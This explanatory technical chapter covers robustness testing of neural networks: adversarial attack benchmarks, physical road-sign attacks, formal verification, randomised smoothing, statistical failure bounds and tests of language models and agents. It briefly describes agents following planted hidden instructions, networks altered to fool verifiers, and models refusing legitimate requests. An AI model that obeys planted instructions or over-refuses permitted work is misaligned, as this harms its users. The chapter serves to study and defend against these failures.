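Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test robustness without depending on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and continue from the best point so far. One of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

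Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack can replace an adaptive one. The RobustBench leaderboard uses both. It runs AutoAttack on every model, accepts results from adaptive attacks, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. These are some of the entries that RobustBench listed in December 2026 for CIFAR-10, where an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels, or about 3%:

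| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Sixth place (MixedNUTS) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Sixteenth place (a "stable neural ODE") | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
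| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second model would rank first on AutoAttack alone. The model in the last row is right on almost 95% of ordinary images, but on none after changes that people would hardly notice.

Robustness is harder to achieve on harder tasks. With 100 categories instead of ten, the leading model scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures are the best listed but may not be the best achievable.

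Adaptive attacks take expert time, which limits how many systems are tested with them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out these attacks when given the paper and code for each defence. The most successful agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another broke 75% of a set rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13% of the real ones. The models date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, and the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks needs to be tested again.

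### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model and then adjusts the model to give the right answers on the altered images:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as long. It may also need more data, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

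Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for some data. In their example with two classes, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, which each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise about 30 times as large. A single weak feature predicts the class little better than chance, but the noise cancels out in the average of all 10,000. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting every weak feature by 0.06.

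| What the model relies on | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Any model that is at least 99% accurate on these data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and more training data would not raise that limit.

Researchers disagree about whether real images are like this. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that some of the altered inputs in the example are not proper adversarial examples, because when the strong feature happens to be wrong, reversing the weak ones makes all the evidence point to the other class, which is then the better answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Very similar images from different classes are so rare that the usual test sets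 contain none, so a model could in principle be both accurate and robust on those sets.

The newest theory supports this side, with large reservations. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider models flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that the boundary of the most robust model lies close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most a constant times ε, the size of the permitted change, if the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with earlier results for simple linear models and include the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues among them, but that theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' example can shift the weak features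 all the way from one class to the other, and the new bound permits a large loss of accuracy for a change that large.

The proof also gives developers little practical reassurance. It limits the distance between boundaries, but the loss of accuracy depends on how many images lie in the gap. For finite data, the number of samples it requires grows like 1/ε raised to a power greater than 1.5 times the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the required number of images would be thousands of digits long.

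In practice, adversarial training still reduces accuracy. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The average loss ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the data and the type of change, among models for which the accuracy of exactly the same design under ordinary training was known. The loss is shrinking, though. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model in 2019 and 14 points less in 2024.

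Training against a stronger attack doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a stronger training attack lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.05% to 78.82% and raised robust accuracy only from 50.70% to 51.09%. Overall, the evidence suggests that the trade-off is probably avoidable in principle for images, but a developer choosing a training method today should expect to lose some accuracy and should measure the loss.

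The measured loss of accuracy depends on which undefended model is used as the baseline. RobustBench's leading model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one in the table, but it is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. The best undefended model that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%, which makes the loss 5.8 points. If undefended models get every attacked image wrong, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when attackers alter more than about 1.5% of images by the first comparison, or 7% by the second. Few road signs are attacked that often, but a company might still accept the loss because an attacker can choose the place where an error does most harm.

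### Tests on real road signs

A roadside attacker can't edit a camera's pixels and has to alter the sign itself. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical attacks need much larger changes than digital ones because the altered sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. It credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first tests on traffic signs. They modelled these varying conditions when searching for an effective pattern, printed the result as black and white stickers, and put them on real signs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that their method could make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

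Those experiments attacked research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack on a commercial system. The researchers had no access to the car's model, but the altered speed-limit signs they printed consistently fooled it in real driving.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) later tested a wider range of commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They found that some attacks always worked against particular functions, but that attacks succeeded much less often overall than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack that hides a sign then has to work in every image until the car has passed, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

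Suppose a car takes 20 images as it approaches a sign, and an attack's success in each image is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of images succeeds against the whole system only 12% of the time. A fake sign that the model accepts in just 10% of images appears on the display 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that success rates measured on the model alone can differ from those for the whole system by about 50 percentage points. Testers should therefore run physical attacks against the complete system and record what the driver sees.

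The operational design domain can appear to exclude such a test. The invented sign reader is intended for undamaged signs, so its maker could argue that a sign with stickers is outside the domain. It is reasonable to exclude a sign bent by a lorry, but attackers can deliberately choose conditions outside the domain. The test plan therefore needs to include any plausible attack by name, even if the domain excludes damaged signs.

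### Are invisible changes worth testing?

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely restrict themselves to tiny changes. This objection is even stronger for a camera in a car, because anyone who can alter the pixels between the lens and the model could replace the whole image. The 0.0% on RobustBench therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary sign reader is about to fail on the road.

Defenders of the pixel test usually reply that it reveals a general weakness. Mądry and colleagues write that the failures show models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". Tsipras and colleagues found some support for this when they mapped which pixels most affected the loss. The maps for adversarially trained models matched what people see in the image much better than the maps for ordinary models did. Ordinary models evidently rely on faint patterns that people ignore,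 which developers have good reason to want to know.

A general weakness should also show up on inputs that weren't chosen to cause failure, but there is little sign of that in the results of Taori and colleagues on new photographs. Protection doesn't even carry over well between kinds of deliberate change. Athalye and colleagues note that training a model against attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives only limited robustness when an attacker's changes are measured in another way.

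The sign reader's pass threshold should be based on attacks that someone could carry out with a printer and a ladder. A white-box pixel test still takes little enough compute to run on every candidate model, and it helps show which parts of a sign the model relies on before anyone designs stickers for the physical test.

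## Proofs and probability bounds

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. A lower limit requires a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer. Software can find such proofs for small networks. For larger ones, testers usually have to accept a weaker guarantee, either about a modified version of the model or about how often it fails.

### Interval propagation

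The simplest kind of proof follows ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Take an invented network with two inputs that answers "sign" if *y* is above 0 and "no sign" otherwise:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = h2 − h1 − 0.5

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (1, 0.5), *y* is 0.5, so the answer is "sign". To see whether small changes could alter it, the tester works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

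| Value | No change | Each input changes by up to 0.10 | Each input changes by up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| h1 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| h2 | 1.5 | 1.30 to 1.70 | 1.20 to 1.80 |
| y | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.10 to 1.10 |

For changes of up to 0.10, *y* is at least 0.1, which proves that the answer stays the same. For changes of up to 0.15, the lower bound is −0.1, which is inconclusive because *y* may never get that low. It doesn't in this case, because both ReLU inputs are positive in this range and *y* simplifies to 2 × x2 − 0.5. The answer stays "sign" as long as x2 is above 0.25, so the true limit is a change of 0.25, twice the 0.125 at which interval propagation can no longer prove the answer.

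The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h2, which needs x1 = 0.85, with the highest h1, which needs x1 = 1.15. No single input has both values. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

Better methods keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. In the example, x1 then cancels out and the lower bound for changes of 0.15 becomes 0.2, which is exact. The bounds become somewhat loose again when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. If the input lies between −1 and 3, for example, the method bounds the ReLU's output between two straight lines, one at zero and one at 0.75 × (input + 1).

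*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is in fact true, and complete if it declares every true property true. By these definitions, interval propagation is sound but incomplete.

### Exact verification

A verifier can make up for loose bounds by dividing the problem into smaller ones, a method called branch and bound. In the example with changes of up to 0.15, it could split the range of x1 in the middle:

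| Range of x1 | Lowest h2 | Highest h1 | Lowest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 to 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The lower bounds for the two halves are both above 0, so together they prove what a single calculation could not. The proof takes more pieces as the change approaches the true limit, from five for a change of 0.20 to 25 for a change of 0.24.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few. An image has thousands, so verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard software solves quickly.

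Constraint solvers use the same fact. The engineer writes the network as equations, adds the permitted range of each input, and asks the solver for an input that makes *y* zero or less. If no such input exists, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample. For changes of up to 0.30, it could return (1, 0.2), and anyone can run the network once on that input to confirm that *y* is −0.1.

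Verification is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so two ReLUs have four combinations and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, however, most combinations never need checking. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to take advantage of this. Its solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects the inconsistency. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, which made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

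### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft and its surroundings, and five outputs that score different turn advisories. Because each input has a physical meaning, engineers can state a property for whole ranges of flight conditions, whereas for camera images they usually have to start from one image at a time.

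ACAS Xu became the standard test case for verifiers, and results on it show how much they have improved. The original proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the latest VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stated property was true in 139 cases. In the other 47, about a quarter of the total, verification found inputs for which the prototypes violated the property.

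Across the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Its results on some of the 24 test sets show where the difficulties are:

| Test set | Parameters per network | Property proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
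| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Almost a third of the cases come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. The winner solved all of those cases, which raises its overall share from 91% to 94%. Some of the other sets are harder than normal use, because their designers removed the easy cases. Developers therefore can't use the 94% figure to tell what share of their own images a verifier could handle.

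A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every case for VGG-16, some of which change only a single pixel, but left 77 of 200 undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind language models and many newer vision models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The test set's designers had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers, and the resulting networks are only about 60% accurate. Another test set uses a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. Exact verification of a full-sized modern camera system is not yet feasible.

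The road-sign result is the most relevant to a sign reader. The set has 45 cases, covering three networks, three images for each, and five sizes of pixel change, and no tool proved robustness in any of them. These networks round their internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory, which may make them unusually fragile. The result still shows that a network can be over 95% accurate on road signs and have no provable robustness on any of the images tested.

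Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the designers of those cases warn that they may not expose wrong answers, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results and solved 3,108 cases, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A company that relies on a proof should repeat it with a second, independently written verifier. Counterexamples don't need a second verifier, because running the network is enough to confirm them.

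### How much accuracy developers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof covers every permitted change. The competition report includes recent figures for networks that developers trained specifically to be easy to verify. A verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images:

| Test images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
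|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 of 255 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), wider network | 1 of 255 levels | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the narrower one but has a lower certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, depending on the undecided images, so it isn't necessarily less robust.

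For changes of 8 levels, the leading model on RobustBench correctly classifies 94% of unaltered images and 74% of attacked ones, compared with 57% and 35% for the certified network. The 35% is a proven minimum, whereas a better attack could lower the 74%. But a developer who wants that guarantee gives up about 36 points of accuracy on unaltered images. A car maker would not accept that loss in a sign reader, so this kind of certification is currently more useful for small changes or simpler inputs, such as readings from a few sensors.

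### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks of a formal method

The international standard for such proofs is Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which ISO/IEC published in August 2023. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC describes three steps:

1. Define the system in a model that captures all its possible behaviours.
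2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Apply a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

For stability, the draft requires a criterion that defines at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The criterion has to hold for the whole range, so passing tests on a set of examples isn't enough. For the two-input network, the inputs could range from 0.9 to 1.1 and from 0.4 to 0.6, the output could be any number, and the expected property could be that *y* stays above 0. The draft also allows an open-ended question, such as how large the stable range is. For the same network, the answer would be a change of just under 0.25 in each input.

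Under the draft, two networks can be compared only if they perform the same task and the tester applies the same criterion, with the same objective, to the same range of inputs. A supplier therefore can't show that its sign reader is better by citing a proof that covers smaller input changes than its competitor used.

The draft says formal methods can struggle with large networks but calls them "still applicable to all types of neural networks". That is true only in the sense that the result may be inconclusive. A report that follows the standard should give the number of inconclusive cases separately. With 60 proofs, 10 counterexamples and 30 inconclusive cases, it would be accurate to report "no counterexample in 90% of cases", but only the 60% that were proved have a guarantee.

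### Randomised smoothing

For networks that are too large to verify, developers can build a new classifier that is easier to reason about. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method when the noise follows a normal distribution. The answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

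radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability that the network gives the top answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If *p* is 0.5 or less, there is no guarantee.

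The guarantee works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case for a given shift, the top answer's probability falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − shift/σ). In the example, the probability is at least 75% after a shift of 0.3. It can't fall to 50%, where another answer could win, until the shift reaches 0.64.

The tester can't know *p* exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and calculate the radius from a lower confidence bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "50", then *p* is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.56 instead of the 0.64 that *p* = 0.9 would give. Even if all the copies agree, the sample size limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous sample of 1,000 certifies a radius of 1.23, and one of 100,000 certifies 1.91.

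The method only needs to run the network, so it works for designs that no verifier can handle. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, where no other certified defence was feasible in 2019, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% for a radius of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet input, this radius allows each value to change by only a third of a brightness level.

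The main drawback is computing time. A sign reader that processes 30 images per second with 1,000 noisy copies each would have to run its network 30,000 times per second. Heavy noise also hides detail, so a larger σ can certify a larger radius but usually lowers accuracy. Ordinary smoothing covers only Euclidean distance, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other distance measures. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that installs the original network to save time has no certificate for the system it is using.

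### Estimating the probability of failure

If neither proof is practical, the tester can still limit how often a model fails. Suppose its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of tests grows as fast as the claim:

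| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

If a test plan allows no failures, a single failure means the tester can't make the planned claim. To allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,740 inputs and has to decide before starting to allow the failure.

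The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions the claim covers. If 150 sign passes produce 20 images each, the company has 3,000 images, but images from the same pass aren't independent. It is safer to count the 150 passes, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

The meaning of the error rate depends on what the tester samples. A computer can quickly add 300,000 random patterns of raindrops to one stored image, and if the answer never changes, fewer than 1 in 100,000 such patterns cause an error on that image. To show that the camera misreads fewer than 1 in 100,000 signs, the tester would need 300,000 real signs. Both results are legitimate, but a release report that gives only "below 1 in 100,000" could mean either.

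In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC calls this approach statistical reliability engineering. An organisation using it sets a critical probability beforehand, and the system passes if its probability of violating the property is lower. This rule doesn't account for sampling error. A model with no failures in 100 tests has an estimated failure rate of zero, which is below any critical probability, but the tests can't rule out a rate of 2.9%. A tester should compare the critical probability with the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not with the estimate.

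### Sampling rare failures

Ordinary sampling wastes most of its tests on inputs nowhere near a failure. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches failures in stages. The method calculates a small probability as the product of several larger ones, just as the chance of five heads in a row is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½.

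For the invented sign reader, the tester could start with 1,000 random raindrop patterns on an image of a 50 sign and record how far "50" leads the next answer in each. The 100 patterns with the smallest leads go on to the next stage. The program copies them until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the lead back above the current level. Then it repeats the process until the level reaches zero, where the answer changes:

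| Stage | The lead is below | Share of this stage's patterns | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 30% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

With 20 small steps per copy, this takes about 101,000 runs of the network. Ordinary sampling would need over three million runs to find ten failures. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds only one more stage. The program can stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so it doesn't search forever for failures that may not exist.

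The splitting method saves tests but supports a weaker conclusion. The 2,995-test rule holds for any network, as long as the tests are independent. The splitting method works well only if the lead shrinks gradually as patterns approach a failure. If errors occur in a small group of patterns surrounded by ones with a large lead, the early stages may discard everything near the group, and the estimate will then be far too low. Running the method several times from new random patterns helps show how stable the estimate is, but every run could miss the same group.

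### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | A proof or a counterexample for every change in the stated set, if it finishes in time | The verifier has no bugs, and the installed network behaves like the one in the proof |
| Interval and linear bounds | A proof, or no answer | The same |
| Randomised smoothing | No change within the radius alters the answer, with a stated confidence | The product uses the smoothed classifier, with the same noise |
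| Ordinary sampling | The failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | Tests are independent and match the conditions in the claim |
| Rare-event sampling | An estimate of a very small failure rate | The search reaches all the important failures |

Unlike the sampling methods, the first three methods cover the worst case, so they protect against an attacker who stays within the stated changes. For natural conditions such as rain, however, the developer often needs to know the failure rate. A proof that covers every possible pattern of drops would fail because of a single pattern that will never occur.

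All these results cover only the perturbations that the tester specified, which in verification are usually small pixel changes. Some work covers more realistic changes, but often only tiny ones. For example, one competition set, MetaRoom, uses camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 cases. Those proofs cover every slant that the second network can draw within the stated range, but those slants may differ from the ones in people's handwriting.

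### When the hardware calculates differently

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so an installed network's outputs can differ slightly from those in the proof and can vary between runs on the same input.

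Szász and colleagues showed that someone can exploit these differences by altering a network so that its behaviour depends on how the hardware calculates. One altered network classified 98% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. None of the verifiers they tested detected all of the altered networks, even though every verifier was sound for exact arithmetic.

Accidental failures of this kind seem to be much rarer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers and found them only for perturbations smaller than about two millionths, which have no practical importance. At the perturbation sizes that researchers normally use, the search found none for any test image. After Murray deliberately altered the networks' weights, the search refuted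 between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, although ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a minor risk for developers who trained the model themselves, but a certificate and a good accuracy score are not enough if the model was downloaded from an unknown source.

Murray also presents a check that allows for rounding in both the network and the check itself. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and on most of the models it certified almost as many images as a check that ignores rounding. It takes milliseconds per image but works only for fairly simple networks.

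Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the same networks with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, false certificates appeared for changes thousands of times larger, up to about 0.009. Developers who reduce precision to fit a small chip may also round the stored weights. This creates a different network that the original proof doesn't cover, so the proof should use the final weights. Szász and colleagues call fixed-point arithmetic, which many small chips use, a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known limit that engineers can include in the proof.

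## Robustness tests for language models and agents

A language model takes text, often with images, as input and writes text in reply. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by browsing websites, running programs or sending messages. Testing either one still requires a property, a metric and a threshold, but all three are harder to define than for a sign reader.

Tests on images rely on a measure of how far an input has changed, but there is no agreed measure for text. Adding the word "never" to the start of "Take the tablets with food" reverses its meaning. "Swallow your pills at mealtimes" means the same as the original but shares no words with it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow the dangerous change and exclude the harmless one. Software can estimate how close two sentences are in meaning, but it is usually a learned model too and makes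 its own mistakes.

A language model's answers are also harder to grade. A speed sign has one correct reading, while a request to summarise a medical report has many acceptable answers and even more that are partly right. People are too slow to grade thousands of replies, so testers often use another language model, whose errors affect the result. Testers can check whether an agent completed its task, such as booking the right flight, but they also have to check that it did nothing harmful along the way.

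Developers of general-purpose models rarely state an operational design domain. Anthropic instead has a usage policy that covers prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk ones, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is almost the reverse of an operational design domain, because it mainly states what the model is not for. A hospital that uses such a model to draft discharge letters can still define a domain for that task and test within it.

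For these systems, "robustness" can mean at least three different properties:

| Property | Where the difficulty comes from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ordinary differences in wording, and chance | A wrong answer to an easy question |
| Misuse resistance | A user who wants prohibited help | The system gives the help |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | A stranger who plants text in material that the agent reads | The agent carries out the stranger's instruction |

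A single score for all three would be misleading. A model that refused every request would have perfect misuse resistance and would be useless.

### Consistency across rewordings and repeated tries

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this variation together with the effect of changing the question. They tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

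They built the test in four steps:

1. They wrote "seed" questions that each need one simple skill, such as counting objects or reordering letters. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote variants of each seed that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture, but needed the same skill. Each variant also had to cause at least one error.
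3. Four people answered each seed without tools, and the researchers dropped seeds that fewer than three of them got right.
4. They removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, which left 136 families of one seed and three variants.

The right answer may differ between variants, so the test measures correctness rather than stability.

Each model answered every question six times, and a language model graded the answers against a reference. The strictest metric is the probability that 16 answers from one family, four per question, are all right. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

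*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / 360

This is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five and 7% for four. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's score, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
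| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest metric. Some drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70% because most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

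The strictest metric therefore mixes inconsistency with inability. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions where its answers varied. A developer can reduce the errors caused by inconsistency by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this does not help with questions that the model always gets wrong.

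Repeating one question is also not enough to find the errors. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of their four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions. A tester who repeated only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

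Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had caused errors, so the 86% figure does not estimate consistency in everyday use. People got 90.8% of the final seeds right, but each person answered a seed only once and saw none of the variants, so the study does not show that people are more consistent than the best models. The grading is also somewhat uncertain. A second model checked the answers marked wrong and judged about 3% of them to be possibly right, but it did not check the answers marked right.

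Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text tasks. Lowering the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its strictest score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A company that tests a model at high effort and then releases it at lower effort to save money has not tested the system it releases.

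### Users who seek prohibited help

To test misuse resistance, testers send a model requests it should refuse and grade its replies. Some tests make the request in a single message, while others spread it over a conversation. Testers also need harmless requests on similar topics, because a model can raise its refusal rate by refusing more of everything. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

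In addition to the model's own refusals, developers use misuse classifiers, which are separate filters that look for prohibited content and block or redirect the exchange. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a misuse result for one doesn't apply to the other. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is only for vetted users. The instructions a product gives its model can also affect how it handles harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of them, as they had with an earlier model, Opus 5.

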